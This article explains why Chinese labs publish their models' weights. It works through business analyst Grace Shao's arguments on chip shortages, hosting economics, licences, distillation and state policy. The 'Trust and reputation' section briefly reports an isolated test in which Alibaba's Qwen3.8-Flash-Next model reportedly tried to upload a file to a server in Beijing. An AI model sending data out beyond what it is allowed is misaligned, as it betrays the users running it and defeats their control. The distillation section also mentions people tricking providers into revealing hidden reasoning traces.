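# Grace Shao on why Chinese AI labs release open-weight models

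## Who Grace Shao is and what an open-weight release involves

Grace Shao is a business analyst in Hong Kong who writes AI Proem, an English-language newsletter about the strategy and finances of AI companies, mostly Chinese ones. Since 2025 she has written repeatedly about why Chinese AI labs give their models away. A lab that has paid to train a language model can keep it on its own servers and charge for access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best systems. Most of the leading Chinese labs instead publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the lab's help. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency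 Xinhua.

### Shao's background

Shao grew up in Vancouver and Beijing, studied finance at the University of Alberta and holds master's degrees from Tsinghua University and Columbia University's journalism school. The Org's *Grace Shao* lists two reporting jobs, one at CGTN, the English-language channel of Chinese state television, and one at CNBC in Singapore, where she covered technology, trade and geopolitics. She joined CNBC in 2019, left about a year later and moved into corporate communications. Her most relevant job for this subject was at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. According to her biography at NuVoices, a collective for women who work on China, she was on Alibaba's international corporate affairs team and helped the company through some of its largest crises. Her own consultancy, Proem Communications, has advised Lenovo, PayPal, Ant Financial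 and Kuaishou, a short-video company with its own AI models.

She began the newsletter in the second half of 2024. She said in a mid-2025 podcast interview, Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, that many stories about Chinese businesses had become stories about geopolitics since the 2018 trade war, and that she wanted to tell them as business stories again. Shao says on the newsletter's page that it has more than ten thousand followers, many of them in American technology, media and finance. She takes sponsorship but keeps her editorial decisions separate from it, and banks and hedge funds sometimes pay for her time. In September 2025 she added a podcast, Differentiated Understanding. Its guests, listed in AI Proem's *Differentiated Understanding Podcast Guests*, include Zixuan Li, who runs global partnerships at the Chinese lab Z.ai, and two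 members of an Alibaba team that builds coding tools.

Few English-language commentators have this much access, and Bloomberg's *Grace Shao on What the World Should Know About Chinese AI* introduced her as "a bit of an insider". Her career also ties her to Alibaba, one of the companies whose conduct she explains. TIME called her a former Alibaba manager when it quoted her, while Fortune and the South China Morning Post, in the extracts she collects under *In the News*, called her an AI analyst and didn't mention Alibaba. Shao told Biyi (2025), in *More Than China Watcher*, that she does not believe in true objectivity and discloses her background so readers can see why she thinks as she does. She also said that she now writes as a business analyst, no longer as a journalist, and that her perspective is not really technical.

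### Her argument and the main texts

Shao argues that Chinese labs publish their weights mainly for practical reasons. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, so the labs are short of computing power, and they have much less capital than their American rivals. She described them to Fortune (2026) as "so compute-constrained, capital-constrained, and talent-constrained" that many spend their resources cautiously. Publishing a model eases the shortage because researchers elsewhere improve on it and foreign cloud companies pay part of the cost of running it. Developers abroad can also try it without having to trust a Chinese server. The lab can still sell services around the model, because most customers would rather pay someone to run it than run it themselves. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, wrote that the turn to openness "was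 not the result of some grand strategy" and came from private companies adapting to the hardware they could get. Shao also recognizes the convictions of some founders and encouragement from the Chinese government as factors.

She developed the argument over about fifteen months:

- AI Proem's *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?* (about May 2025) began with a BBC presenter's question about the difference between the two terms. Shao's answer dwelt mainly on price.
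- AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* (August 2025) is a profile of Yang Zhilin, whose company makes the Kimi models. Here she added a push from the government to her earlier reasons.
- AI Proem's *China's Genius Pipeline, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the Lab Financials Question* (early 2026) follows Moonshot's change from closed to open models and looks at the finances of two labs that had just gone public.
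- AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* (about May 2026) treats openness as a way for poorly equipped labs to share the cost of research.
- The interview with Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (June 2026) took her views on open models and the competition among Chinese labs to a wider audience.
- The Fortune commentary (4 August 2026) is joint work with Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's AI institute, and its arguments belong to both of them.
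- Shao and Graylin, in *Virtual Fireside* (August 2026), put questions to each other. Shao's half of the exchange is the fullest recent statement of her views.

Much of her evidence comes from conversations with people at the labs, whom she often does not name. In the DeepSeek V4 article, for instance, she repeats a report from Chinese AI circles that DeepSeek delayed the model for almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips, adding "If true". In *Virtual Fireside* she says she is no expert on Chinese policy. Her evidence is most useful on how the labs earn money and how their staff explain their choices. Her claims about technical questions or the intentions of officials in Beijing need support from other sources.

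### What a lab publishes and what it keeps

A language model consists of a fixed structure, its architecture, and a very large set of weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well and gives useful answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A lab pays the large cost of training before the model earns anything, whereas the cost of inference grows with every request. Companies measure and price inference in tokens, small units of text that are often shorter than a word.

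To run a model, a user needs only its weights, a description of its architecture and perhaps some standard software from the developer. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) and its accompanying glossary describe an open-weight model as one that people with access to these can run, study and modify. Moonshot released more than this with Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Xinhua reported that the company published the model's 2.8 trillion weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure.

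An open-weight release can still leave a lot out. Shao wrote in AI Proem that when DeepSeek publishes a model, rival labs do not necessarily get the full training recipe, the mix of training data, or the low-level code that makes the model run fast on particular chips. They do get a working model to test and take apart, and usually a report on its design, which is enough to borrow ideas from but not to repeat the training.

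The common name for these models, "open source", is therefore loose. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program. A strictly open-source model would come with its training code and enough information about its data for another team to recreate it. Shao told Analyse Asia that the Chinese models are "essentially open weight", though she uses both terms in her writing. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, draws the same distinction in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model.

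Licences also vary. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets companies use, change and sell the model freely. Other labs attach conditions. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian researchers at Hugging Face, told Shao in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that Moonshot was the first to restrict commercial use and that MiniMax then went further. Both labs wanted to stop other companies from earning money on a model without paying the lab that made it.

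### What a user can do with the weights

The most direct way to use an open-weight model is self-hosting, which means downloading it and running it on one's own machines. Users can also train the model further, for example on a company's own documents. Some developers use it for distillation, in which they train another model on its outputs, usually to give a smaller model some of the abilities of a larger one. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so developers can do it with closed models too, and American commentators have accused Chinese labs of building their systems this way.

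Self-hosting the largest models is hard. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, several times the memory of the biggest AI chip, so it has to run on many chips. Shao also points to the costs of power, maintenance, upgrades, monitoring and security, and the work of keeping the chips busy and the answers quick. She doubts that many users do this.

Most users instead pay a host to run the model. Their software sends requests through an API, a paid connection to the hosted model, and the host typically charges by the token. The host may be the lab that made the model or an inference provider, a company that runs models made by others. Shao and Graylin name Groq and Fireworks as examples of inference providers, and point out that when an American provider runs a Chinese model in the United States, the customer's data stay there. In either case, as Shao puts it in *Virtual Fireside*,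 the customer is paying for "managed inference" and not for permission to use the weights.

Customers can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, only by paying for access through the developer or a licensed partner. If the developer raises the price or withdraws the model, they have to accept it or switch to a different model. Users of an open-weight model can move the same model to another host or run it themselves, and Shao thinks this limits how much a lab can charge. The lab also gives up control over how the model is used, because it cannot recall the copies and users can remove its safeguards. Shao calls this "a genuine trade-off".

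### The five labs in Shao's account

Shao's article on DeepSeek V4 gives each of the main Chinese labs a speciality. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, works on what she calls the foundation layer, meaning architecture, efficient inference and, lately, making models run on Huawei chips. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and can deploy them through its large cloud business and its shopping and office software. Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, designs its Kimi models for long texts and for agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. MiniMax concentrates on voice and video as well as text, and on cheap inference. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and aims its GLM models at programmers and business customers.

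The division is less clear in practice. Moonshot moved into Z.ai's area in January 2026, when it launched a coding agent, Kimi Code, alongside its K2.5 model, and Shao stresses that the labs compete for customers, researchers and chips. Their finances also differ, since Alibaba can make money from other businesses, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have to earn it from their models.

### From Llama to DeepSeek R1

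Three years before Kimi K3, Chinese labs lagged behind in open models. Stanford HAI begins its account in October 2022, when the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Chinese labs hurried to respond, and many built their first models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In late 2023, a top-ten ranking of open-weight models on Hugging Face included no Chinese models. Citing Morgan Stanley figures, Shao noted in AI Proem that Chinese companies held four of the ten places by about May 2025, with a Qwen model in first.

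Qwen accounts for much of that climb, and Alibaba had been working on it long before DeepSeek became famous. According to Wang, the Qwen team was among the first in China to see a business case for openness, and its models almost replaced Llama as researchers' default choice. Managers at other companies were unconvinced. Wang told Shao that they were willing to release a model that was not very good, but preferred to keep it private if it was good enough to sell.

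DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, when it published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 could compete with leading American systems at a much lower cost. This alarmed investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Several Chinese companies then moved away from closed models. Baidu began to publish the weights of some of its main models. Moonshot, which had also kept Kimi closed, released Kimi K2 with open weights in July 2025, a change that The Wire China (2025) traces to DeepSeek's success. Users downloaded K2 from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times within 48 hours.

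## The commercial reasons for giving model weights away

A lab that publishes its weights lets anyone, including competitors, sell a model the lab paid to develop. Shao thinks Chinese labs accept this because they would do worse by keeping their models closed. Foreign developers would hesitate to trust closed Chinese models, few buyers would pay extra for them, and the labs lack the chips to serve users worldwide by themselves.

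### Trust and reputation

Shao calls an open release a "branding decision" for a Chinese lab that wants customers abroad, because those customers can then use the model without sending data to China. Wang, the former Hugging Face employee, told Shao in AI Proem that an open-source model on a user's own laptop "will never betray you".

That claim is a little too strong, because a model can misbehave on any machine. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses, said that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Stan (2026) mentions the incident in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* as one reason Alibaba has come under scrutiny. Open weights do at least let outsiders run such tests on machines they control.

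Reputation is the other part of the branding argument, and Moonshot is the clearest example. By the end of 2024, its Kimi chatbot had more than 20 million monthly users, second in China only to ByteDance's Doubao, but Moonshot had gained much of that audience through advertising. Wang said the company was spending tens of millions of yuan a year on it, and that the new users soon left because Kimi felt no different from other chatbots. ByteDance and Tencent could absorb such costs, but a start-up could not do so for long. Then DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with almost no promotion. Shao recounts in AI Proem that Moonshot stopped most of its advertising, paused or slowed several consumer products, switched from closed to open models and began to look for growth mainly overseas.

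According to Wang, executives at the Chinese labs had learned that the top score among open models was their best advertisement. Openness also helped them hire, since researchers want their names on work that others can see. Some companies that keep their best models private release weaker ones solely to help with hiring, which Wang compared to offering a company perk.

Technicians at Moonshot told a contributor to the Australian policy site The Strategist in May 2026 that the company's research team favoured open models, while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed ones. The account, published in *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, is awkward for Shao because the people responsible for sales doubted the commercial case for openness.

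### What buyers will pay for

As evidence that customers resist paying, Shao cites a Morgan Stanley survey of chief information officers in China, published in May 2025. In the survey, 83 per cent of companies preferred open-source models because they could adapt them and run them privately, and only 21 per cent would pay a premium for closed-model software. The companies also planned to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on hardware and a smaller share on software. Shao reported the results in AI Proem under the heading "No One Wants To Pay". She had expected consumers to want free products but was surprised that businesses did too.

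The figures don't fully support the heading. The respondents were in China, so their answers are weak evidence about the foreign developers the labs hope to win over. They gave flexibility and privacy, not price, as their reasons for preferring open models. A company that refuses to pay a premium for closed software may still be willing to pay someone to run an open model.

Price rises in 2026 suggest that many customers will pay for hosted access even when they can download the weights for free, which fits Shao's claim that they are buying managed inference. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83 per cent in the first quarter, and use of the API grew by 400 per cent. On 13 August DeepSeek published new weights for V4-Pro and raised its peak-hour price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. These figures come from *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu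 (虎嗅网) about how open-model companies charge.

### Chip shortages and outside hosts

The launch of Kimi K3 shows how outside hosts can relieve the chip shortage that Shao and Graylin consider a reason Chinese labs release open-weight models. Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only on its own platform. Three days later it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power.

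After Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, other companies could supply the missing capacity. More than ten inference providers soon offered K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Some providers only resell access and pass each request back to Moonshot, which adds no capacity. Together AI, DigitalOcean and others split the model across their own chips and answer the requests themselves, so Moonshot no longer bears the cost. TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026) describes how the American provider Baseten supplies K3 even to businesses that use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

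The rush for K3 complicates the argument about trust, because the first customers were paying for a service that only Moonshot could run. But many of them may have been in China, and all of them could expect Moonshot to release the weights. According to the technology blog Interconnected, Moonshot promised the release when it launched the model, so the promise came before the halt in subscriptions, although Moonshot's managers may well have foreseen the shortage.

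Export controls affect how Chinese labs build their models, but a lab can economize on chips without giving its weights away. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said the company trained K2 and its reasoning version with about 1 per cent of the resources of the top American labs. Alibaba designed part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to be easy to move off chips that are short of memory. Constantin (2026) connects this choice to the controls in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

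ByteDance is a counterexample. It faces the same controls and publishes some models, but it keeps its flagship image and video generators closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that Tencent and Baidu also offered their leading language models only as hosted services in spring 2026. All three companies can reach users through their own popular apps, so they have less need for developers abroad to discover their models.

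Moonshot's history also suggests a commercial motive. The company faced the chip controls from the start, but it kept Kimi closed until advertising had failed to retain users and DeepSeek had shown that open models could attract them.

A shortage of money can even lead a lab to stop releasing its weights. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in April 2026 that Chinese labs were starting to close their best models because they needed the revenue. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, against about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. Scarcity alone therefore cannot explain why labs release weights. But a lab with no spare chips gives up little by releasing them, because other companies can then serve customers it would have turned away. This matters most to a lab such as Moonshot, which has few other ways to reach those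 customers.

### How the labs earn money

The labs sell access to their models through APIs, charge subscriptions for chatbots and coding tools, and install and adapt models for businesses. Z.ai, for example, reported revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025. Almost three-quarters of that, 534 million yuan, came from installing models on customers' own systems. The other 190 million came from its API, where revenue had nearly tripled in a year.

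Wang described less obvious methods. Labs often train a model in two stages, first a general base model and then a version tuned to follow instructions. A lab can publish the tuned version and sell the base model, which other companies need for some kinds of further training. It can also withhold the software that makes the model run efficiently. He estimated that outside hosts need about three months to learn to run a new model well, and by then the lab has released the next one.

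That head start may be smaller than he suggests. Moonshot charges about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The American hosts Together AI and Modal charge roughly the same, and DigitalOcean charges slightly less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that no outside host could match his company's costs, but DeepSeek's price rise in August gave those hosts more room to compete.

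A simple illustration, with invented round numbers, shows why most customers pay a host at all. Suppose a company can rent a suitable server for $20,000 a month or use an API at $1 per million tokens. The two cost the same at 20 billion tokens a month:

$20,000 ÷ $1 per million tokens = 20,000 million tokens

To reach that volume in a 30-day month, the server would have to process about 7,700 tokens per second without stopping. If it can't, the company will never break even at that price. A company that needs only 2 billion tokens would pay $2,000 for the API, a tenth of the cost of the server. Engineers' wages raise the break-even point further. A higher API price lowers it, to about 6.7 billion tokens at $3 per million.

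Shao has never assumed that this income will be enough. In an August 2025 profile in AI Proem, she compared Moonshot's plan to becoming the Nvidia of language models in China, supplying models for other companies' products. She saw a weakness in the plan, because those companies would own the apps and the relationship with the user, and could replace Kimi with a cheaper open model or one of their own. She thought it was too early to rule out profits for companies like Moonshot, and suggested that it might sell custom training or supply unbranded models to Chinese technology firms. About six months later, she still thought Moonshot had not explained where its steady customers would come from.

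When MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they gave investors a first detailed look at the finances of AI labs. Shao cites a note by the research firm Bernstein, which put gross margins on their key segments at 60 to 70 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, such as the chips that answer requests. Research spending is deducted from what remains, and both companies were spending several times their revenue on it. For example, a lab with $100 of sales and a 65 per cent margin keeps $65 after serving its customers, so if it spends $300 on research, it loses $235.

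### The charge of dumping

Some American commentators have accused China of "dumping" cheap models on the United States to drive American labs out of business. Shao and Graylin cite the export controls in reply. Their reply addresses motive, but the charge also depends on prices and costs.

In trade law, dumping usually means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home. Alibaba did the reverse with its Qwen3.8-Max model in August 2026, charging more overseas than in China. Customers in China paid 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million input tokens and 36 yuan (about $5.10) per million output tokens, while customers overseas paid $2 and $6. The prices come from *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

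People also use the word for selling below cost to ruin a competitor. MiniMax and Z.ai don't seem to be doing this, since both charge considerably more for their main services than it costs to provide them. The price rises at Z.ai and DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile with a plan to undercut American labs until they fail. But the Bernstein figures cover only parts of two companies' businesses, and they exclude Alibaba, which can support its models with profits from its other businesses.

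A milder version of the complaint is true. The labs' revenue does not cover their research, so investors are paying for models that anyone can download, and American companies have to compete with those models. Shao and Graylin themselves point out that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 per cent less per task than OpenAI's similar GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. But American labs also spend heavily ahead of revenue. ChinaTalk observes that the leading ones can burn through tens of billions of dollars, which their Chinese rivals cannot afford to do.

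### Free riding and stricter licences

The same hosts that relieve a lab of its inference costs can take its customers, a problem that Wang called free riding. Makers of open-source databases had the same problem with cloud companies, and several, including MongoDB and Elastic, changed their licences from 2018.

Chinese labs began to do the same. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its terms a year later, which appear with the model in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, are much stricter. The table compares what several labs require of a company that wants to sell access to their models.

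| Model | Date | Main condition for a commercial host |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Display the model's name in very large products |
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | Obtain written permission for any commercial use |
| MiniMax M3 | About June 2026 | Obtain permission if the product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Sign a separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
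| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Sign a separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Obtain permission, whatever the revenue |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August 2026 | Keep the standard MIT licence notice |

The K3 threshold counts all revenue of the host and its affiliates, not just revenue from Kimi. A cloud company with $10 billion in sales therefore needs an agreement before it serves its first K3 customer, while a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access does not need one. Companies that use the model internally are exempt. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models already exceeds it. It affects fewer companies in China, where the largest independent provider, SiliconFlow, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

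Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max also protect its own apps. They apply to coding and office assistants as well as hosts, and list Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants. Developers of translation or shopping tools are free to use the model.

These licences are good evidence that the labs regard free riding as a real loss. They have also given Moonshot a way to be paid for inference that it does not run. In August 2026 it was seeking up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. Amazon added the model to Bedrock, its hosted-model service, on 21 September under a revenue-sharing arrangement, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DigitalOcean also has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which includes help with running K3 and early access to the next model. It is unclear how much these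 arrangements bring in. Huxiu judged in August that the new licences had given the labs a place in negotiations but no significant reported revenue.

### Alibaba's policy in December 2026

Alibaba has changed how openly it releases its Qwen models several times. It required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use the first ones, released in 2023. It later moved many models to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, to attract developers. In spring 2026 it released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and it also kept Qwen3.7 closed.

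In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. This was the first time it had opened a model in its top "Max" class, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed. Its most powerful models had also been closed before August, so this was a return to its earlier practice rather than the end of a long tradition of open flagships.

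Alibaba still gives smaller models away. In early December it released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model has 35 billion weights, about a seventieth of the number in Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba designed it to run on users' own machines. Developers who want the flagship have to use Alibaba's API or apps.

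Shao's argument fits the small models well, because they bring developers to Qwen without taking much revenue from Alibaba's paid services. Alibaba keeps the weights of its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than overseas customers paid for Qwen3.8-Max at its launch, but no other host can now use the weights to undercut Alibaba.

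## Shared research, soft power and the role of the Chinese government

Shao argues that Chinese labs save scarce money and computing power by building on one another's published work. She calls this an "unintentional result" of the labs' separate business decisions to release their models. In AI Proem in August 2025, she cited the American investor Bill Gurley, who likened the process to a remix in which each lab starts from what the others have released. When Alibaba withholds a model's weights, rival labs can't study that model.

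### How labs build on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the clearest example. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 without describing how it trained the model. Other labs tried various ways to reproduce it. Then DeepSeek released R1 and described its method, and Wang told Shao in AI Proem that open developers soon converged on that approach.

DeepSeek also contributed GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Wang considers the most widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model's better answers. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. For example, if one of four answers to a maths problem is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the right answer more likely. Earlier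 methods usually needed a second large model to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and helps labs with few chips.

Labs reuse DeepSeek's designs as well. According to Wang, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has an architecture very similar to DeepSeek's, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 uses many DeepSeek components. Large Chinese models generally share a design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion weights but uses about 95 billion (4 per cent) at a time. A lab that starts from a proven version of this design can avoid repeating many of the failed experiments behind it.

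Shao thinks DeepSeek V4 did something similar for hardware, by showing other labs how to run a large model on Huawei's chips. It is unclear how much they needed to be shown. Nathan Lambert, who works on training models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, toured most of the leading Chinese labs shortly after V4 came out. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, that every company with many users had worked out how to run its models on Huawei chips. But he said that only Nvidia's chips work for training large models, and he dismissed the idea that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's.

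### The dispute over a "base layer"

Shao made a stronger version of her argument to Lambert, saying that after V4, DeepSeek was starting to look "like a base layer for China". She said other labs, most with only 100 to 200 people, would quickly adopt its engineering advances and concentrate on their own specialities.

Lambert agreed that the labs were specializing but doubted that DeepSeek was the foundation for their work. A lab designs a model around its chips, training data and plans for serving users, so a method that helps DeepSeek may not help Moonshot. Researchers at other labs told him that they test DeepSeek's ideas and find that some don't improve their models. They also thought V4 was more intricate than necessary, and Lambert himself thought some of its methods looked "a little fake" or too dependent on DeepSeek's setup. DeepSeek was the one major lab his group could not visit,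 so he did not hear its view.

He also pointed to the labs' spending on pre-training, the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If DeepSeek were a true base for other labs, they would download its pre-trained model and pay only for the later stages. Instead, they pre-train their own models at great cost. One lab told Lambert how long its run had taken, and he thought a failure might have threatened the company's survival.

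Wang's examples and Lambert's objection are compatible. Moonshot and Z.ai borrowed designs from DeepSeek, presumably after testing them, but still paid for their own training runs, so sharing reduces the cost of finding good ideas much more than the cost of building a model. Lambert thought the labs could survive an extra year if they pooled their resources, and that China would save a lot of computing power if DeepSeek published its full training code and the others adopted it. He expected neither to happen because the labs compete too fiercely. Even when they start from the same open code, they adapt it privately and don't contribute their improvements back. Shao's phrase "unintentional result" describes this kind of sharing better than "base layer" does.

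### Convictions and careers

Some people at the labs also believe in openness for its own sake. Lily Ottinger, who visited several labs for ChinaTalk, recalled in its July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi* hearing researchers say that openness was in their blood. She said they had learned from open-source software before the AI boom and wanted to give something back.

Shao reports that Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, fears a future in which a few people control AI, and thinks open models could prevent it by spreading the technology more widely. But he seems to have said this while Kimi was still closed, in a podcast recorded more than a year before her August 2025 profile. His belief may be sincere, but it did not lead Moonshot to open its models until the business case changed.

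Commercial motives explain DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, less easily. Minutes of a four-hour meeting he held with investors leaked in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concluded that he sincerely regards building artificial general intelligence as the only problem worth solving now. He had so little interest in consumers that DeepSeek considered closing its chatbot. He seemed to take for granted that future AI would be open, and he expected China to drive down its price as it had with manufactured goods. DeepSeek's permissive licence fits these views. DeepSeek can also afford it, since it expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from business customers this year.

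Lambert gave conviction less weight. He told Shao that it is easy to speak in ideological terms while a company is releasing its models, and that Mark Zuckerberg did so at Meta and later stopped. He thought the labs had more to gain than to lose from releasing theirs. For instance, Moonshot was happy when the American coding company Cursor adopted a Kimi model, because the adoption gave Moonshot credibility even if Cursor paid nothing.

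Openness also benefits individual researchers. Academic scientists build careers on papers that carry their names, and Wang argued that those who join a secretive company lose this record and may find it impossible to return after five years. If the company publishes its work, everyone knows what they did, and they can move between universities and industry. Shao was not fully convinced. She asked whether researchers focused on claiming credit for their own part would neglect the model as a whole, a worry she had heard from a researcher at Google DeepMind. Wang replied that a public record makes people more careful. His argument explains why staff press for openness and why it helps with hiring, but executives still decide what a lab releases.

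### The distillation dispute

American critics attribute the labs' progress to a reliance on distilling American models. Shao and Graylin reply that the lack of advanced chips forced Chinese labs to improve their architectures. This reply is weak because a lab can design an efficient architecture and also train the model on Claude's answers.

Elsewhere Shao distinguishes "smart" distillation from "dumb" distillation. The distinction allows for differences in skill, since two labs could use the same outputs and get very different results. It does not cover how a lab obtained the outputs, whether it broke the provider's rules, or how much of the finished model's ability came from those outputs.

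Lambert distinguished between developers who pay for an API and train on its answers and those who try to trick the system into revealing its reasoning traces, the steps it works through before answering. These traces are more useful for training than the answers, and providers try to hide them. Lambert had little sympathy for Anthropic's complaints about paying customers, though he accepted that the company could ban them. He did not know how common the trickery was, and thought the evidence Anthropic had published did not show theft on an industrial scale. He also worried that a broad ban on distillation would hurt academics and small companies, which use it all the time.

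Wang went further and compared distillation to learning from books. He said DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1 so that others could distil it. That is a good defence of distilling R1, but it doesn't cover models whose makers forbid distillation. Wang's answer to those makers is that nobody should own text written by AI, since the AI learned from human work. He added that he is not a lawyer.

A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars or more for temporary exclusive rights to specialized training data. Chinese labs, the researcher said, wait two or three months for those rights to expire and then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. She thought this helped explain why Chinese models trailed American ones by some months.

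None of this shows how much Chinese models owe to distillation. That matters for openness because a lab that gained part of a model's ability at low cost has less to lose by giving the model away. But distillation would not explain why the lab chose to publish, since a company can distil other models and keep its own closed.

### Shao's changing account of the state

In August 2025 Shao wrote in AI Proem that openness was a philosophical choice and a necessity, "but now a top-down driven movement as well". A year later she and Graylin denied that openness came from a "grand strategy". The two statements are consistent if the earlier one refers to what the government did after the labs had begun releasing open models, as the word "now" suggests.

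The history of the releases supports this reading. Alibaba was publishing Qwen models in 2023, and that August China restricted access to Hugging Face, according to a timeline in *Artificial Intelligence* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A government planning to lead the world in open models would be unlikely to cut its own developers off from the main site for sharing them. Baidu and Moonshot, meanwhile, kept their main models closed until DeepSeek's success. In *On China's open source AI trajectory*, written in 2025 for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert similarly concluded that companies had probably chosen openness to catch up with American competitors and gain users quickly. He also called AI a fringe issue for Beijing before DeepSeek became famous, which is too strong, since the government had set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030.

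Official support followed in March 2025, when China's main economic planning body said it wanted to develop a system of open-source models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, the government presented the spread of AI to poorer countries as its answer to the Trump administration's AI plan. Shao took this as the first public embrace of open source at the national level, although the planning body had endorsed it four months earlier. On 31 July the government approved its "AI+" plan, which Lambert says includes targets for open models and ways to fund them. The city of Beijing set a goal of three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to make large models open.

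Xi Jinping personally backed the policy at the conference in July 2026, when he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about his message to the labs. Ottinger thought Xi might be reassuring researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. Aqib Zakaria suspected that some labs wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to.

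If it was a warning, Alibaba ignored it four months later when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. The government's known incentives are also mild. Wang told Shao that students can earn extra university credit for open-source work and that Shenzhen awards points towards housing for contributions on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. These schemes reward individuals for contributing to any open software and do not pay labs to publish weights. "Top-down driven" is therefore an overstatement. Officials encouraged a practice that already suited many companies, and others remained free not to adopt it.

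Shao plays down both the state's funding and its competence. She told Lambert that most labs receive no government subsidies and often don't want them, and that local officials fund AI institutes partly to have something to put in their reports. But in the same conversation she said DeepSeek had been "kind of nationalized", willingly or not, because it took state money, became secretive and relied on Chinese staff and technology. Lambert replied that a real nationalization would be obvious and had not happened.

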